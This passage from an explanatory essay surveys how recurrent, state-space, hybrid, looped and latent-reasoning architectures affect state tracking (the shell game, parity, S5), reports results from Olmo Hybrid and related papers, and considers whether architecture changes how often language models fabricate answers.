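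A recurrent network keeps a state, a fixed-size list of numbers, and updates it at every token. The same layer uses the new state for the next token, so the number of layers doesn't limit the number of updates. In the shell game, a single recurrent layer can hold the current arrangement and apply a thousand swaps one after another. Merrill and colleagues trained a one-layer recurrent network on their 60-state version of S5, and it learned the task at every length they tested.

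The price is slow training. The network can't process token 1,000 until it has finished token 999, whereas a transformer processes a whole training text at once. State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, try to keep the state without this delay. Their update is

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where hₜ is the state after token t, xₜ is the input, and Aₜ and Bₜ are matrices. This update is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. A computer can therefore multiply A₂ by A₁ and A₄ by A₃ at the same time, then combine the results, just as a transformer can combine swaps in pairs.

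Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba are nevertheless limited to TC0, like transformers. S4 uses the same matrix A at every step, so k steps multiply the state by Aᵏ, which a circuit of fixed depth can compute. Mamba's matrix changes with the input, but it is diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied only by its own multiplier at each step. A circuit of fixed depth can compute the product of these multipliers too. The product is the same in any order, so the multipliers can't record the order of a series of swaps.

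In the experiments, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the S5 sequences got longer, though often fewer than a transformer. When Merrill and colleagues let the input determine a full matrix instead of a diagonal one, one layer was enough. The update was still linear, so it could run in parallel. Merrill and colleagues left open whether such a model would work at the scale of a real language model.

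### A switch that multiplies by −1

Even a light switch is too much for some of these models. Suppose each token either flips the switch or leaves it alone, and the model has to output whether the light is on. This is the parity problem, and a state of one number can solve it. The number starts at 1, a flip multiplies it by −1, and any other token multiplies it by 1:

start: 1
flip: −1
flip: 1
no change: 1
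flip: −1

The sign shows the position of the switch, however long the sequence is.

The original Mamba allows only multipliers between 0 and 1. If a flip multiplies the state by 0.5, the state goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, until the values are too small for the computer to tell apart. The model could add 1 for each flip instead, but the total would keep growing, and a later layer would have to learn which totals are odd.

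*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended an earlier proof of this limit to models whose matrices aren't diagonal. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. If every eigenvalue is zero or positive, repeated flips make the state settle or grow without limit, but never alternate. The proof depends on how the computer handles arithmetic, since *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs an exception that relies on rounding.

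Grazzi and colleagues widened the permitted range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. They trained models to compute the parity of strings of up to 40 bits, then tested them on strings of up to 256 bits. With the wider range, diagonal models went from random guessing to a perfect score.

Gated DeltaNet, a more recent linear recurrent design, uses matrices that can mix the numbers in the state. Leaving out a factor that makes old information fade, it multiplies the state by

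I − βkkᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the token, and β is between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − β, so none is negative. Replacing β with 2β allows eigenvalues down to −1.

For example, if the two stored values are 7 and 3, k = (1, −1)/√2, and β = 1, the original matrix replaces both values with their average, 5, which erases the difference between them. The extended matrix swaps them, giving 3 and 7, which is the operation the shell game requires.

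Grazzi and colleagues prove that products of such matrices are enough to recognize any regular language. Their modified models, pretrained with up to 1.3 billion parameters, did about as well as the originals on ordinary text.

### Olmo Hybrid and its transformer twin

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this design at a larger scale in *Olmo Hybrid*. They started from Olmo 3 7B, a transformer in which three-quarters of the layers attend only to recent tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues, and kept full attention in every fourth layer. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3, and they trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens. Its training was similar to Olmo 3's but not identical, partly because it used a newer data mix in the later stages.

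Hybrid models keep some attention layers because a recurrent state has limited room. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer stores 512 MiB, while a Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 MiB, however long the text is. The recurrent layer therefore can't retain every detail that a later question might depend on.

Merrill and colleagues first trained small models from scratch on short programs. The models had to follow swaps among five variables, look up one bit in a long list, or combine the two tasks in programs that swapped pointers into a list.

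| Task | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet only | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow swaps | accuracy falls quickly | near-perfect | near-perfect | 36% at 128 updates |
| Look up a bit | near-perfect | 68% at 128 bits | perfect | perfect |
| Do both | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | near-perfect | 57% at 128 swaps |

Guessing would get about 20% right on the swaps and 50% on the other tasks. These results are good evidence that the architecture matters when a model has to answer immediately, because the models differed mainly in their layers and their accuracy changed as the theory predicts. However, the training programs revealed some of the variables' values along the way, which ordinary text rarely does.

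The full-sized hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same score on MMLU. The table compares the models at later stages of training.

| Test | Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | before post-training | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | before post-training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | before post-training | 67.3 | 70.9 |
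| General questions | before post-training | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| Finding details in 64,000 tokens | before post-training | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| MMLU | after post-training | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | after post-training | 23.5 | 10.1 |

The scores for finding details come from versions that used the same method to handle longer text. With a different method, the hybrid scored 85.0.

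Better state tracking probably doesn't explain these gains. In a set of smaller models, hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues did about equally well on ordinary text, and both beat the transformer at most sizes. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, which links the hybrid's faster learning to the wider range of problems it can solve.

The large hybrid also didn't learn to follow swaps from its ordinary training. On StateBench's general tier, Olmo Hybrid scored at chance, as Olmo 3 did. Recurrent models trained directly on the benchmark did much better, so the hybrid seems to have an ability that it didn't learn to use from its training data. Changing the architecture therefore removes one obstacle to state tracking but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it.

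The low AIME score also suggests that a new architecture can bring new problems. Merrill and colleagues reused post-training data designed for the transformer and expect better-suited data to help. They also found that the hybrid's scores dropped sharply under some common software settings, and suspect that small rounding differences build up as the state passes from token to token. Storing the state with more precision largely fixed the drop.

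### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes each token through the same stack of layers several times, so it can do more sequential steps without more parameters. *Inside the Loop* (2026) tested looping on a task in which every node points to another and the model has to follow a given number of pointers. A block of four layers, run eight times, solved the task in every training run. An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers never solved it under the same training, but did with a lower learning rate or extra feedback on its middle layers. Both networks had enough depth, so looping here made the method easier to learn.

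A model with a fixed number of loops still can't follow a text beyond some length. Mozer and colleagues point out that each new state still has to be higher in the network than the last one, so looping only delays the point at which the layers run out. The number of loops would have to grow with the length of the text, and even that may not be enough. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a looped transformer that ran once per symbol got 68.2% of S5 strings right at length 40 and none at length 1,000. An LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, got 99.9% and 85.8% right at those lengths. The paper promotes a rival method, so both of these models may be less well tuned.

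Recurrence can be added to looping. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports that one such model tracked five objects through 256 swaps with 97.3% accuracy. A transformer scored 0.85%, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. At 512 swaps, the recurrent looped model averaged 55.7%, with large differences between training runs. When each step could be any rearrangement of the objects instead of a swap, accuracy at 512 steps was no higher than 1.43%.

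Mozer and colleagues argue that tracking an arbitrary state indefinitely requires steps that can't run in parallel during training. Gated DeltaNet avoids much of this sequential computation because its updates are linear, but a network with unrestricted updates can't avoid it.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

A model can also reason in its hidden states instead of in words, which researchers call latent reasoning. One method, Coconut, feeds the last layer's hidden state back in as though it were the next token. A hidden state can hold more information than a single word, and the model doesn't have to choose one wording of an intermediate result.

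Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built this kind of reasoning into pretraining. Their Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and run their layers up to four times per token. After each loop, a small extra network, the exit gate, estimates whether to stop. If trained only to reduce prediction errors, the gate would drift towards always using the last loop, because the loops it uses most get the most training. So they added a term to the training objective that favours spreading its use across the loops.

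They report that the two models matched ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Looping saves memory more than computation, since four loops take roughly as much computation as a network four times as deep. Other developers trained the larger transformers on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

The other drawback of latent reasoning is that nobody can read it. Zhu and colleagues say that Ouro's internal steps agree better with its final answers than a written chain of thought does. That may make the steps more faithful, but a user sees only the answer. METR found in its tests that written reasoning was most informative on tasks that a model couldn't do without it, and latent reasoning would remove the text from those tasks.

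### Why a new architecture may still fabricate

A network that tracks a million swaps without error still can't work out a stranger's birthday. The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues proved depends on the training data, the number of possible errors and the model's calibration, and it has no term for attention or depth.

The same bound therefore applies to a recurrent or hybrid model that is calibrated and hasn't been post-trained. Diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right, also learn a probability distribution over texts. They might avoid some errors that start with a premature "yes" or "no", because they don't have to settle the first word before the rest. But they have no better way than left-to-right models of finding a date that wasn't in the training data.

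The theory predicts the same minimum error rate for all these designs, but their actual error rates can differ because a better architecture can still remove errors on tasks such as following swaps.

Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiments fit this division. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining facts. Looping should therefore help a model answer where someone's mother was born if it has learned who the mother is and where she was born, but not if it is missing one of those facts.

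Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are close to the pair of models needed to test whether architecture affects fabrication. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts, Olmo Hybrid got 25.1% right and Olmo 3 got 20.8% after a post-training stage that taught them to reason. After the last stage, the scores were 21.0% and 20.7%. But these figures measure only accuracy. The published results don't separate false answers from refusals, so a model that got 21% right could have answered all the other questions falsely or declined most of them.

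Purely recurrent models could fabricate more than transformers when the answer is in a document the user supplies. Merrill and colleagues tested Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model without attention, on finding details in long texts. It scored 68.2 with 4,000 tokens, 23.8 with 16,000 and 0 with 64,000. A model that has lost the relevant line has to abstain or make something up. The test didn't measure which Falcon Mamba did, and the model's training differed from Olmo's, but the result is a reason not to assume recurrence makes answers more reliable.

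### LeCun's proposal to stop predicting text

Yann LeCun, who argued that errors in generated text must add up, proposes a larger change than new layers. He would build systems around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. The model predicts in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. The system then searches for actions whose predicted results meet its goals. On this view, a language model fails because it produces the next word without first working out the consequences.

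The results so far are mostly about the physical world. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind that learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 60 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects. Meta connected it to a large language model so that it could answer questions in words.

This is evidence that a world model can support planning, but not that it would fabricate less. A system can learn from video that dropped cups fall, because they do so consistently. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a world model, like a language model, would have to look them up or abstain. LeCun's design might make abstention easier to enforce, since one of its goals could be to state only what it has evidence for. But developers can also add an outside check, such as the Licensing Oracle, to a transformer, or reward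 it for abstaining.

### Experiments on matched models

To test state tracking, researchers could add the same programs and stories with frequent changes of state to the pretraining data of a transformer and a hybrid of equal size. They would then test both models on much longer sequences, first without letting them write intermediate steps and then with enough room to write down every state. If only the hybrid succeeded without intermediate steps, that would confirm that its recurrent layers help. If the gap disappeared once both models could write the steps down, the architecture would matter mainly for speed and for answers that a model has to give immediately.

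For fabrication, the set should include a transformer, a recurrent model, a hybrid, a looped model and a diffusion model, all trained on the same text about invented people. Researchers would control how often each fact appeared and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, before post-training and again after rewarding every model identically for abstaining. They would also have to compare the models at equal calibration, because Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that no calibrated model will have an error rate below a minimum determined by the rare facts. If one architecture learned to abstain more accurately than the others from the same rewards, that would be the clearest sign that architecture affects fabrication as well as state tracking.
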